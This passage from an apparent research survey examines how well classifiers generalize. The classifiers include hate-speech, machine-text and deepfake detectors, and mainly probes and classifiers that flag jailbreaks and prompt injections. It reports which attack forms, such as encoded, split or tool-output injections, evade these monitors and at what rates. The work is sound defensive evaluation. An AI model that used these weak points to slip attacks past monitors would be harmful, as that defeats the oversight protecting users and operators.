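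Kim and colleagues replaced the controlled words with either invented spellings, such as "bahufowu", or new symbols added to the model's vocabulary. They searched T5's pretraining text to confirm that the invented spellings didn't occur in it. Each new symbol had a vector that pretraining had never adjusted. Accuracy fell to between 64% and 69% with invented spellings and to between 6% and 32% with new symbols. Kim and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalize.

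They also controlled for difficulty by testing the same words in new sentences but in their familiar role. The figures below leave out test sentences with entirely new structures.

| Controlled words | Accuracy in the familiar role (%) | Accuracy in the new role (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97 | 96 |
| Invented spellings (four kinds) | 70 to 78 | 74 to 80 |
| New symbols, random starting vectors | 79 | 37 |
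| New symbols, other starting vectors | 38 to 40 | 7 |

With invented spellings, the model did at least as well in the new role as in the familiar one, so the whole loss came from the unfamiliar spellings, not the new pairing. Only the new symbols produced a combination gap, which was more than 30 points.

On the version with new symbols, a small T5 model without any pretraining scored 75%, while the fully pretrained model of the same size scored 28%. Removing prior exposure can't explain why the pretrained model did so much worse. Pretrained models seem to handle untrained vectors badly. Kim and colleagues regard this as evidence that the model doesn't apply general rules, since such rules would work for any symbol. The invented spellings are the closer comparison for monitors, because an attacker can make up a word or a code but can't add a symbol to the monitor's vocabulary.

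Sun and colleagues later confirmed that replacing the words lowers the scores of pretrained models but not of models trained from scratch. Other evidence suggests that exposure is only part of the benefit of pretraining. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that pretraining only on non-English text, or even only on computer code, also improved results on SCAN and COGS, although both tests are in English. Those models can hardly have memorised the withheld English sentences. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse, so the pretraining data has to resemble language to some degree.

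Exposure to a combination during pretraining doesn't guarantee success on it either. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) acknowledges that its models' pretraining data may have included the withheld combinations, but the models still did worse on them than on a random split. Uselis and colleagues found that even LAION-400M, a pretraining dataset of 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple".

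One reply to the objection is that controlling the fine-tuning data is enough, because reading a sentence is a different task from translating it into a formula. Kim and colleagues answer that such a test shows whether a model can adapt to a task when some combinations are missing from its fine-tuning data, but not whether it can handle a combination it has never seen.

An operator mostly needs to know whether a monitor catches attacks, not why. A monitor that catches role-play attacks about fraud is still useful if it does so because its underlying model was trained on a lot of crime fiction. A small combination gap therefore suggests that the monitor will also handle other pairings that are about as common in the pretraining text. But it is weak evidence that the monitor will catch a technique attackers invent after pretraining ends, and the gap may change if the developer switches to another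 underlying model.

A tester studying new techniques can copy the design with invented words. The tester makes up a code instead of using Base64, which is all over the internet, and trains the monitor on harmful and harmless requests about chemistry and hacking written in that code. The main test uses the code for requests about fraud, and the control uses it for new requests about chemistry and hacking. If the monitor does badly on both, the code is hard to read. If it does badly only on fraud, and a monitor also trained on coded fraud requests does well on them, the problem is the new pairing of code and topic.

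## Detectors of hate speech, machine-written text and deepfakes

Detecting hate speech, machine-written text and deepfakes (faked images or videos of people) is much closer to a safety monitor's task than SCAN or CFQ is. These detectors sort each input into a few classes, their false alarms can block legitimate content, and people try to evade them. Researchers have also labelled much of the data by two factors, such as the subject of a text and the model that wrote it, so combination holdouts would be easy to build, but most published tests withhold whole levels of a factor instead.

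### Balancing the training data for hate speech

Real hate speech pairs particular insults with particular groups. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of comparisons with terrorists, which people often aim at Muslims. A detector trained on real posts may learn this pairing and miss the same comparison when it targets someone else.

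The researchers started from PLEAD, a set of 3,535 English posts in which annotators had labelled the relevant phrases. In "Artists are parasites", "Artists" is the target and "are parasites" is a dehumanising comparison. The post doesn't count as hate speech because artists are not a protected group. Other labels mark threats, negative opinions, hate entities (such as hateful organisations), support for hate crimes, and negative stance, where the writer rejects someone else's hateful view.

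They then wrote a grammar that generates new combinations of these phrases. In slightly simplified form:

- post → context, plus targets, expressions or both
- targets → any number of targets and hate entities
- expressions → any number of dehumanising comparisons, threats, negative opinions, expressions of support and negative stances

The context is harmless text from a real post, such as "I love it when she comes along with us".

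To balance the data, the researchers grouped phrases with similar meanings and kept 40 groups of protected targets and 20 groups of each kind of expression. The 40 target groups and 20 groups of dehumanising comparisons form 800 pairings. The simplest posts that make such comparisons include 16 examples of each pairing, or 12,800 in total. Each target also had to appear equally often in every class of post, so that no target's name would predict the label.

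These requirements conflict only for posts that support hate crimes. Such support makes a post hateful only when it concerns a hate entity, so pairing it with every protected group would have added many harmless posts and upset the balance between classes. To avoid this, the researchers inserted extra phrases that don't affect the label. About 70% of the combinations have no insertions, and the rest have up to seven. One language model drafted a post from each combination, and a second revised it. After discarding failures, the researchers had 364,261 synthetic posts, which they called U-PLEAD.

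### A drop in one direction only

Calabrese and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to mark threats. They trained one version on real posts and the other on a similar number of balanced synthetic posts. The scores are F1 over the marked words.

| Training posts | Tested on real posts | Tested on balanced posts |
|---|---|---|
| Real (PLEAD) | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| Balanced (U-PLEAD) | 73.0 | 76.1 |

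The detector trained on real posts lost 17 points on the balanced posts, although its training data included every threatening phrase in the test. Most of its errors were missed threats. Calabrese and colleagues conclude that the detector had not learned to recognise a threat independently of the surrounding words.

Differences between synthetic and real text could also explain the result, but only if they hurt detectors more in one direction than the other. If moving from synthetic to real text hurt detectors as much as the reverse, the detector trained on synthetic posts should have done badly on real ones, but it came within a point of the detector trained on real posts.

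One such difference is complexity. A detector trained on U-PLEAD sees both simple posts and posts with many extra phrases, while PLEAD's labels never include these inserted phrases. The balanced posts may just be a harder test, regardless of which pairings they contain.

The labels also differ, because PLEAD's annotators marked only one harmful element when a real post contained several. Calabrese and colleagues use this to explain why the detector trained on balanced posts marked "too many" threats in real ones. The incomplete labels could also explain the larger drop, because a detector trained on them may learn to leave some threats unmarked.

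In the paper's example, the detector caught "should be shot" in a direct insult but missed it in a sentence about what some people believe about Indigenous Australians. Both sentences contain another insult, so incomplete labels alone would not explain the difference. But the second sentence changes the target and turns the threat into a reported opinion, so the example doesn't show which change caused the miss.

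It would help to train a third detector as a matched control, using synthetic posts from the same language models with PLEAD's natural pairings, the same number of inserted phrases and complete labels. If it scored about 57 on the balanced posts, the pairings would be the likely cause. If it scored about 76, the cause would be the text or the labels. Without that control, the result suggests a combination gap but does not measure it.

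### The eight TARGET tests

The researchers also built TARGET, a set of eight tests with over 1,000 synthetic posts each. They compared detectors trained only on real posts with detectors trained after 75% of the real posts were replaced with balanced ones. The table gives micro F1 scores, which are close to plain accuracy here, for the version of Gemma that marks phrases and then derives the label from them by rule.

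| Test | What is absent from U-PLEAD | Real posts only | 75% balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Targets | 56.3 | 60.1 |
| 2 | Harmful expressions | 60.4 | 59.7 |
| 3 | Negative stances | 75.8 | 63.2 |
| 4 | Targets and harmful expressions | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| 1b | Hate entities | 20.9 | 30.9 |
| 2b | Expressions of support | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| 3b | Negative stances, in posts about hate entities | 66.8 | 64.4 |
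| 4b | Hate entities and expressions of support | 21.3 | 26.9 |
| Geometric mean | | 46.9 | 50.3 |

Every test includes at least one phrase that is absent from U-PLEAD, so none is a combination holdout. Most are closer to level holdouts, and tests 4 and 4b withhold two levels. But these levels are withheld only from a detector trained on U-PLEAD alone. The "new" harmful expressions came from groups of PLEAD phrases that the researchers had not used in U-PLEAD, so the detector trained on real posts may already have had them in its training data. This could have hidden some of the benefit of balanced data.

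The 3.4-point gain in the geometric mean is modest, and the ordinary average rises by only about 1.2 points, from 51.6 to 52.7. The geometric mean reflects proportional improvement, so it gives a lot of weight to tests 1b and 4b, where scores started near 21. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the style of the language models, since the same ones wrote U-PLEAD and TARGET. Balanced data was not a substitute for real data, as a detector trained only on U-PLEAD scored 46.8 on TARGET and did much worse on real posts.

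The biggest loss was on test 3, which contains only harmless posts. Balanced training made the detector better at finding harmful phrases in unfamiliar contexts, and it then raised more false alarms on posts that quoted hate speech to reject it. A second version of Gemma, which labels the whole post without marking phrases, improved on this test from 59.4 to 70.6. The extra false alarms therefore seem to come from combining balanced data with a rule that turns marked phrases into a label.

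TARGET's labels are also unreliable. A domain expert checked 100 posts from each test and found that about 76% were labelled correctly. Gemma's average score was 52.7, so it was right on at most roughly 69% of the correctly labelled posts, and wrong labels don't explain all its errors. But they make differences of two or three points hard to interpret.

### Are the withheld pairings realistic?

If the training data contains all the common pairings of insults and groups, a combination holdout has to test uncommon ones. Calabrese and colleagues object to the usual design because a detector's score on insults that nobody directs at a particular group may be weak evidence of how it performs on real posts.

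They respond by moving the unrealistic pairings into the training data, where implausible posts help break the link between insults and groups. They then put new phrases in the tests to imitate real situations that moderators face, such as a policy that starts to protect pregnant women or a news event that creates a new form of abuse. They say it isn't feasible to collect enough real posts with every required combination, but report that they also tested their detectors on real posts from PLEAD.

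This is a sensible answer for content moderation, but it leaves new pairings of familiar phrases untested. The objection is also weaker for monitors when attackers choose the pairing. Someone who wants help with fraud can put the request in a role-play story or in Base64, and an odd choice may work better because the developer didn't expect it. The objection is stronger for pairings of domain and format, such as a scam letter inside a code file. A tester could have reviewers rate each cell's plausibility, then report results for the plausible cells separately.

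### Machine-written text

Data for testing detectors of machine-written text can naturally be arranged in a grid, by domain and by the model that wrote the text. In *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) built such a grid for English with five domains and six models, usually with about 3,000 texts per cell. In their main English experiments, they trained each detector on a single cell, then tested it on texts from either a different domain or a different model.

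Detectors usually did very well on the cell they trained on, but the best detector for a new domain was often not the best for a new model. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, was the strongest across models, with an average accuracy of 95.9% on abstracts of scientific papers. But when trained on Wikipedia articles and tested on Reddit answers by text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, RoBERTa scored close to chance, while ELECTRA, another pretrained model, reached 87.9%.

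Wang and colleagues also ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, without any further training. Its recall shows how strongly the two factors can interact.

| Recall (%) | Wikipedia articles | Peer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | 87.2 | 70.8 |
| **text-davinci-003** | 53.8 | 96.2 |

If the effects of domain and model simply added up, GPTZero would catch 53.8 + 70.8 − 87.2 = 37.4% of the peer reviews by text-davinci-003. It caught 96.2%, so the interaction is nearly 59 points. A tester therefore can't safely estimate a missing result from those for neighbouring combinations. Outsiders don't know which combinations GPTZero trained on, so they can't tell from this result whether novelty mattered.

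*MAGE* (2023) extended the grid to ten domains and 27 models from seven families, and withheld one family or one domain at a time. The best detector, a fine-tuned Longformer, had an average recall (the mean of its recall on human and machine text) of 90.5% with nothing withheld, 86.6% on new families and 68.4% on new domains. The threshold caused much of the drop on new domains, where the detector flagged 62% of human-written texts as machine-written but still had an AUC of .93.

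In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) updated this benchmark to 30 models and kept its ten domains and seven families. They trained a simple linear classifier on 284 measurable features of a text, such as vocabulary variety. One of their tests covers all 70 pairs of domain and family. For each "held-out pair", they removed the whole domain and the whole family from training, so the test is not a combination holdout.

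| What is new to the classifier | Cells in training | AUC | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | .969 | .835 | .832 |
| The family | 60 | .957 | .729 | .624 |
| The domain | 63 | .964 | .809 | .800 |
| Both | 54 | .951 | .689 | .602 |

The loss looks severe in macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine text, but AUC barely changes. El Attar and colleagues attribute such differences to scores shifting relative to the threshold, but the make-up of the tests probably matters more. The full test set has similar numbers of human and machine texts, while a single pair has on average about 2,870 human texts and 440 machine texts, and F1 depends on that ratio. Average recall, which doesn't depend on the ratio, fell only from .838 to .808.

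In the 70-pair test, families with more models in the data had higher macro F1. OPT (nine models) scored highest, followed by LLaMA (six), FLAN-T5 (five), OpenAI and BigScience (three each), and GLM and EleutherAI (two each). A family with more models has more machine texts in the test, which raises F1, so the ranking doesn't reliably show which family's writing is hardest to detect.

False alarms are still a problem. The accuracy and average recall together imply that the classifiers in the 70-pair test caught nearly all the machine-written text but mistook about a third of the human text for machine-written.

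The same data could support a true combination holdout. For each pair, the researchers would train one classifier on the other 69 cells and another on all 70, using the same amount of text for both, and then compare the two.

El Attar and colleagues also tested one classifier on four new domains and two new models. Its AUC was .92 on text by GPT-4 and .84 on text by the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same human texts for comparison. Macro F1 across both models was .811 with all 284 features and .894 with only three vocabulary measures. Many of the other features were apparently shortcuts that didn't generalize. But one of those three measures counts words that occur only once in the whole test set, so a detector that sees one text at a time couldn't compute it in the same way.

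### Deepfakes and the three DF40 protocols

DF40, a benchmark released in 2024, contains images from 40 methods of faking a face. The methods fall into four categories: swapping one person's face for another's, reenactment (making a face copy someone else's expressions), synthesising a whole face, and editing a face. The benchmark has three standard protocols, which Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *R²M*, describe as follows:

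- Protocol 1 varies the forgery method and keeps the same data domain, meaning the collection of videos that the images come from.
- Protocol 2 keeps the forgery category and changes the domain.
- Protocol 3 uses new forgeries and new domains.

In the terms used for monitors, the first two can serve as level holdouts, and the third withholds two levels. None of them tests a new pairing of a familiar forgery and a familiar domain.

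Park and colleagues trained a specialist detector for each of three categories and a pooled detector on all three. All the training images came from one domain, FaceForensics++. Their method, R²M, merges the specialists into a single detector that adjusts to each image. The table shows AUC.

| Detector | Familiar domain: swap | Reenactment | Synthesis | New domain (Celeb-DF): swap | Reenactment | Synthesis | Protocol 3 |
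|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap specialist | .995 | .912 | .766 | .959 | .690 | .603 | .612 |
| Reenactment specialist | .923 | .999 | .742 | .505 | .915 | .099 | .439 |
| Synthesis specialist | .676 | .814 | .999 | .618 | .621 | .989 | .749 |
| Pooled | .962 | .997 | .978 | .759 | .860 | .366 | .665 |
| R²M | .983 | .995 | .998 | .886 | .919 | .898 | .818 |

The pooled detector's average AUC of .979 under Protocol 1 doesn't measure performance on new forgeries, because the detector trained on every category in that test. The specialist detectors averaged .998 on the category and domain they trained on, .954 when only the domain was new, .806 when only the category was new, and .523 when both were new. Changing both lowered the average by about .475, roughly twice the sum of the separate losses (.044 and .192). Part of that drop comes from the reenactment specialist, which scored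 .099 because it usually rated real faces as more suspicious than synthetic ones. Without that result, the average with both new is still only .61. The exact size of the interaction is uncertain because AUC can't rise above 1, which may have hidden some of the weakness in the easier tests.

A combination holdout could help explain the pooled detector's score of .366 on synthesised faces from Celeb-DF. The detector was trained on synthesised faces, but on nothing from Celeb-DF. Adding real, swapped and reenacted faces from Celeb-DF to its training data would leave only the combination of synthesis and Celeb-DF unseen. A much better score would then mean that the unfamiliar domain had caused most of the poor performance.

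Deepfake studies differ in what they mean by "domain". *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) trains on one DF40 category, tests on all four within FaceForensics++, and calls a change of category "cross-domain". *VERITAS* (Tan, Lan and colleagues, 2025) has separate tests for new generating models, new kinds of forgery and new domains. Earlier detectors did well on the new models but poorly on the new forgeries and new domains. The domain test also includes new forgeries and new models, so a low score there can't be attributed to the domain alone. *DeepfakeGenome* (2026), a benchmark with 100 forgery algorithms, has one protocol for familiar algorithms in a new domain and another in which both are new.

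### Test images that were already in training

A test set described as held out may still contain training data. Pereira, Ransom and Mitchell (2026), in *When Are Predictions Enough?*, examined the test sets for eight DF40 generators that the benchmark treats as unknown. Of 17,925 test entries, 11,886 (66%) also appeared in the benchmark's pooled training set under the same file path. Comparing image features computed by a detector raised the total to 12,893 (72%).

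| Generator | Test entries | Also in the pooled training set |
|---|---|---|
| StyleCLIP | 3,824 | 3,824 |
| StarGAN-v2 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| CollabDiff | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Midjourney | 1,882 | 1,882 |
| WhichIsReal | 2,001 | 988 |
| DeepFaceLab | 149 | 149 |
| HeyGen | 101 | 50 |
| StarGAN | 3,968 | 0 |

The file paths matched only in the pooled training list, so this problem doesn't affect detectors trained on a single category. It probably doesn't affect Park and colleagues' pooled detector either, because they trained it on 24 chosen methods and report using no data from Protocols 2 or 3. Some test sets also contain duplicate images. For example, StarGAN-v2's test set has 4,000 entries but only 1,024 distinct images.

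The ranking of two methods can reverse when test images no longer appear in training. Pereira and colleagues compared combining existing detectors' final predictions with combining their internal features. For four detectors of the same design, combining features scored .024 AUC higher on the standard split, where test images appeared in training. When the researchers held out one generator at a time and removed matching images from the combiner's training data, combining features scored .074 lower. They caution that the two set-ups differ in other ways, so the image overlap may not be the only cause.

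Prior exposure to test images doesn't guarantee a high score. One detector's training list contained every Midjourney test image, but its AUC on them was only .697. Comparing file paths doesn't find all such duplicates, and it missed 1,007 of the repeated entries in DF40.

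## Prompt-attack classifiers tested on withheld attack types and datasets

Most holdout tests of safety monitors remove a whole dataset or attack type from training. These level holdouts show how much a random split can overstate performance, and some reveal what a monitor learned to detect instead of harmfulness. They don't test whether a monitor can handle a new pairing of parts it saw in training.

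### Withholding one dataset at a time

Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets such as a password. Fomin trained probes on the activations of four language models at the end of the user's message.

The random split was five-fold cross-validation. Fomin divided the prompts at random into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four. For the level holdout, Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a near-identical one, leaving 17 datasets, then trained 17 probes, each on all but one dataset, and tested each probe on the dataset left out.

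| Monitored model | AUC, random split | AUC, dataset withheld | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | .999 | .920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | .996 | .912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | .998 | .845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | .998 | .829 | 16.5 |

(The AUCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9 points, slightly more than the reported figure.)

Keeping a separate test set would not have exposed the problem. Six of the datasets come with official test sets, and the Llama probe's AUC on those was .997.

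Prompt difficulty explains little of the gap, because the same prompts appear in both tests. Some of the gap may come from scores shifting between probes. Fomin pooled the scores of all 17 probes before computing the AUC, so a harmful prompt scored by one probe is compared with a harmless prompt scored by another. If one probe gives all its prompts low scores, the pooled AUC falls even when that probe ranks its own prompts well. The best threshold ranged from .01 on two datasets to .73 on another, so such shifts probably did occur.

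Results also varied widely between datasets and models. InjecAgent is a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools. When it was withheld, the probe on Llama 3.1 caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Probes on larger models did not always do better, since those on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 caught 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on which layer they read.

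### When the source gives away the label

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class (six are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless), so a probe can predict the label by recognising the source dataset. The Enron collection, for example, consists of ordinary office emails, all labelled harmless. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails when its training data included Enron, and 17.4% of a larger sample when Enron was withheld. The training data still contained other emails when Enron was withheld, but many of them contained injections.

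Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. This shows that the harm probes could have used the source dataset as a shortcut, but not that they did.

The mixed datasets, which contain both malicious and harmless prompts, help show how much the single-class datasets matter. Half of the prompts in Jayavibhav are malicious, so a classifier can't infer a prompt's label by recognising that it came from this dataset. Accuracy there still fell from 94.5% on the official test set to 69.1% with the dataset withheld. It fell by 18 points on Qualifire, which is 40% malicious, but by only 1.2 points on SafeGuard and 2.5 on Deepset, which are also mixed.

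Source recognition therefore can't be the whole explanation. A mixed dataset may also contain shortcuts, for instance if one group wrote the attacks and another wrote the harmless prompts. The definition of "malicious" may also differ between datasets, in which case a probe can't learn the withheld dataset's definition from the others.

Fomin also reports an average gap of 12.5 points across five mixed datasets. The average rises to 41.1 points with BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. The higher figure doesn't fit the main results, where accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1% when it was withheld. BIPIA's gap therefore can't exceed 36.9 points, and the average including it can't exceed about 21. Fomin must have used a different set-up for this analysis, and the drops on individual datasets are safer evidence.

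### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin looked for shortcuts directly with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations using a few features from a long list. Each feature ideally stands for a single concept, such as role-play or garbled characters. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 has 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active on a typical token.

Fomin trained a probe on these features and recorded the weight w<sub>j</sub> that it gave to each feature j. Fomin then retrained the probe without each dataset i in turn and recorded the new weight w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup>. The coefficient retention of a feature is its worst result:

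r<sub>j</sub> = min<sub>i</sub> w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> / w<sub>j</sub>

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. Leaving out one particular dataset lowers the weight to 0.3, while leaving out any other keeps it at 1.8 or higher. The feature's retention is then 0.3/2.0 = 0.15. A negative retention means the feature switched from counting towards harm to counting against it, or the reverse.

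Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was .5 or less. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama 3.1, and 22 of 50 (44%) were on Gemma 3. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of .3 and 56% with a cut-off of .7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least one and a half times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a developer who compared only those rates would have trusted them.

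A feature can have low retention without being spurious. Mosscap, the main collection of attempts to extract a password, accounted for six shortcuts, more than any other dataset. A feature that correctly recognised password extraction would lose most of its weight when Mosscap was removed, because it would help classify very few of the remaining training prompts. Low retention shows that a feature depends on one dataset, but a person still has to judge whether that dependence is a mistake.

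Removing the 14 features barely changed the result either. The average AUC on withheld mixed datasets went from .867 to .866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

### Remedies and wider holdouts

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama 3.1 and one on Gemma 3. The table shows how each changed accuracy on withheld datasets.

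| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Training the probe so that a second classifier can't name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting each dataset by the inverse of its size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of its size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
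| Removing the 22 shortcut features (Gemma 3) | +0.7 |

The second row best shows why the gap is hard to close. Deleting 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry information about harm. The effect of the remedy in that row varied widely, with a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset of email injections and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately, and better settings might help. But all seven reweight or remove what the training set already contains, and none adds the missing kinds of prompt, such as harmless tool output to contrast with InjecAgent's injections.

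Fomin also withheld whole attack categories, which lowered overall accuracy by a further 2.6 points. Accuracy fell most on plain harmful requests, from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets in that category, AdvBench and HarmBench, are similar, so in the narrower test, training on one had partly prepared the classifier for the other. Accuracy fell by only one point on jailbreaks and by less than one on indirect injections. The drop on jailbreaks may be understated, because several of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks and seem to have stayed in the training data.

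An attack's category poorly predicted whether the probe would catch it. With one dataset withheld at a time, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests.

### Withholding attack types, and the effect of 24 examples

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, withheld attack types instead of datasets. If planted instructions always sit in the same part of a prompt, a monitor can learn the position and ignore the content, so Akhi crossed the label with the position when generating the data. Most of the 5,441 prompts contain a task for an application and a quoted document, with an extra instruction either inside the document or after it.

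| | Inside the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious instruction** | 1,010 prompts | 707 prompts |
| **Harmless instruction** | 858 prompts | 858 prompts |

A harmless instruction inside the document might ask a colleague to correct a due date. Guessing the label from position alone is correct for 54.4% of these prompts. Akhi also wrote harmless prompts that use words common in attacks, such as "ignore" and "override".

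A fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, scored 100% on a random split in all three training runs. About 70% of those test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Akhi then withheld three attack types: encoded or otherwise disguised text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy on this second test set was 75.5%. Flagging every prompt in this set would have scored 66.0%, because 811 of the 1,229 are malicious.

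The comparison with that baseline greatly understates the classifier's usefulness, because the baseline flags every harmless prompt, while the classifier flagged about 6% of them. The 75.5% score also depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught 18.2% of the encoded attacks, 88.1% of the split ones and every attack of a familiar type, even though the wording and documents were new. Encoded attacks caused about four-fifths of its errors, so a test set with fewer of them would have given a much higher score.

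Akhi next added 24 of the withheld attacks, 15 encoded and nine split, to the training set, where they made up about 0.6% of the data. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test subset containing the remaining attacks of those two types and all the harmless prompts. Adding 120 examples instead of 24 did not raise accuracy further. Using a quarter of the other training data gave about the same accuracy on the full test as using all of it.

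Memorised templates don't explain the improvement. Akhi ran a version in which the test attacks used different encodings and opening phrases from the 24 examples, and the classifier caught all of them. But the subset contained no harmless prompts in encoded or split form, which was a serious omission. Akhi wrote 200 more prompts to fill that gap, again with new encodings and new ways of splitting.

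| Correct answers (%) | Without the 24 examples | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded, malicious | 23.3 | 96.0 |
| Encoded, harmless | 92.0 | 9.3 |
| Split, malicious | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Split, harmless | 76.7 | 35.3 |

The classifier had learned to flag the form of a prompt. Averaged over malicious and harmless prompts, its accuracy fell from 58% to 53% on encoded text and from 86% to 68% on split text. The apparent 30-point gain came largely from blocking encoded prompts that it had previously let through.

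This is close to an accidental combination holdout with harm as one of the factors. The training data contained plain malicious, plain harmless and encoded malicious prompts, and the classifier failed on harmless encoded prompts. Akhi plans to add examples of these, which is the obvious remedy, but they may not be enough if a model this small can't decode the text at all, because it would then have to block all encoded prompts or none.

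Such a large effect from so few examples suggests that the pretrained model could already tell encoded text from ordinary text and only needed to learn which label to attach. If so, the 18.2% reflects the lack of labeled examples more than the difficulty of the attack. If even two dozen examples of the withheld type remain among 4,000 training prompts, the test no longer measures performance on an unseen attack type. Testers should therefore search the training data for the withheld attack instead of relying on category labels.

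Changing the source of the prompts hurt performance at least as much as changing the attack type. Akhi's classifier caught 22.2% of 60 human-written injections from the public Deepset dataset. A published classifier trained on Deepset's training data caught 98.3% of the same injections, but it also flagged 332 of Akhi's 418 harmless prompts.

### Transfer between attacks and between datasets

The probes with the narrowest training transferred worst. Wang and colleagues, whose rewritten prompts were discussed earlier, trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, so a prompt's dataset always determined its label. Across seven language models, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate on familiar data. On two new harmful datasets, they caught between 0% and 43.4% of the prompts, and probes on models with at least 70 billion parameters did no better than those on smaller models.

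Variety in the training data seems to matter a lot. For Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15.2% or 41.7% of AdvBench, depending on which harmful dataset they were trained on. Fomin's probe for the same model was trained on 16 datasets and caught 90.8%. Some of that advantage came from HarmBench, which was among the 16 and is similar to AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, which they count as further support for their conclusion about surface patterns. This is weak evidence, since almost any method can succeed when a prompt's source reveals its label. A stronger result is that three of the language models, when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, judged at least 96.5% of prompts correctly on each of four datasets, including the two on which the probes had failed. The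 probes had therefore not learned to detect, from the models' activations, harm that the models could recognise.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came closer to isolating the attack. They applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests, so testing on a withheld method introduced no new topics. Their probes predicted whether an attack would get a harmful answer, which is a different task from flagging attacks. When the training data included every method, accuracy was above 80% on three of the five monitored models and at least 70% on the other two.

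They then withheld each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing, except on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, where all the probes transferred better. A probe that does worse than guessing has probably learned a feature that correlates with success in the other attacks and with failure in the withheld one. Since the training data covered the same topics, the drop in accuracy must come from the method or from its pairing with particular requests.

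In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) trained text classifiers on one dataset at a time and tested each on three others, for 12 train-test pairs. The table shows the accuracy of their standard classifier, with results on familiar data in bold.

| Trained on | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | BeaverTails | TomGibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
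| WildGuardMix | **94.4** | 92.5 | 68.3 | 77.6 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.6 | **95.5** | 58.3 | 72.9 |
| BeaverTails | 74.3 | 68.4 | **82.2** | 66.6 |
| TomGibbs | 57.3 | 59.7 | 57.8 | **95.3** |
| *Flagging everything* | 53.1 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 63.4 |

The average over the 12 directions is 70.3%. The two best results come from a pair of datasets that share some prompts, and without those two results the average is 66.1%. The test prompts are the same within each column, so differences down a column come from the training data.

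Training on WildGuardMix and testing on TomGibbs gave 77.6%, but the reverse gave 57.3% and flagged 82% of harmless prompts. TomGibbs is much smaller, and its attacks all rely on word substitution. BeaverTails labels describe a question together with its answer, while labels in the other datasets describe only what the user wrote, so moving a classifier between them changes the definition of harm as well as the text. Qiu and Li's alternative method, which compares a prompt with typical harmful and harmless examples, averaged 71.9%. It raised fewer false alarms (33% instead of 47%) but missed more attacks (26% instead of 17%).

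Detectors can score higher on a new dataset than on familiar data. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained a range of detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on three new collections. A different detector had the best macro F1 on each. On a collection that paired injections with harmless prompts designed to look suspicious, a simple detector based on word frequencies did best, scoring .81 compared with .60 on familiar data. On a collection of new harmful requests, the fine-tuned models' recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 74% to 34% for DeBERTa and from 55% to 44% for RoBERTa, another small pretrained model.

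Three of these studies tested the second version of ProtectAI's widely used prompt-injection classifier. It had the highest accuracy of any detector on Akhi's test, at 93.6%, and did well on the encoded attacks, but it also flagged 88% of harmless encoded prompts. Fomin found that it caught 8% of indirect injections. Akinrele and Gowda measured a macro F1 of .72 on an ordinary injection benchmark and .45 on the one with suspicious-looking harmless prompts, where its recall at a 1% false positive rate was zero.

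### Detection over time

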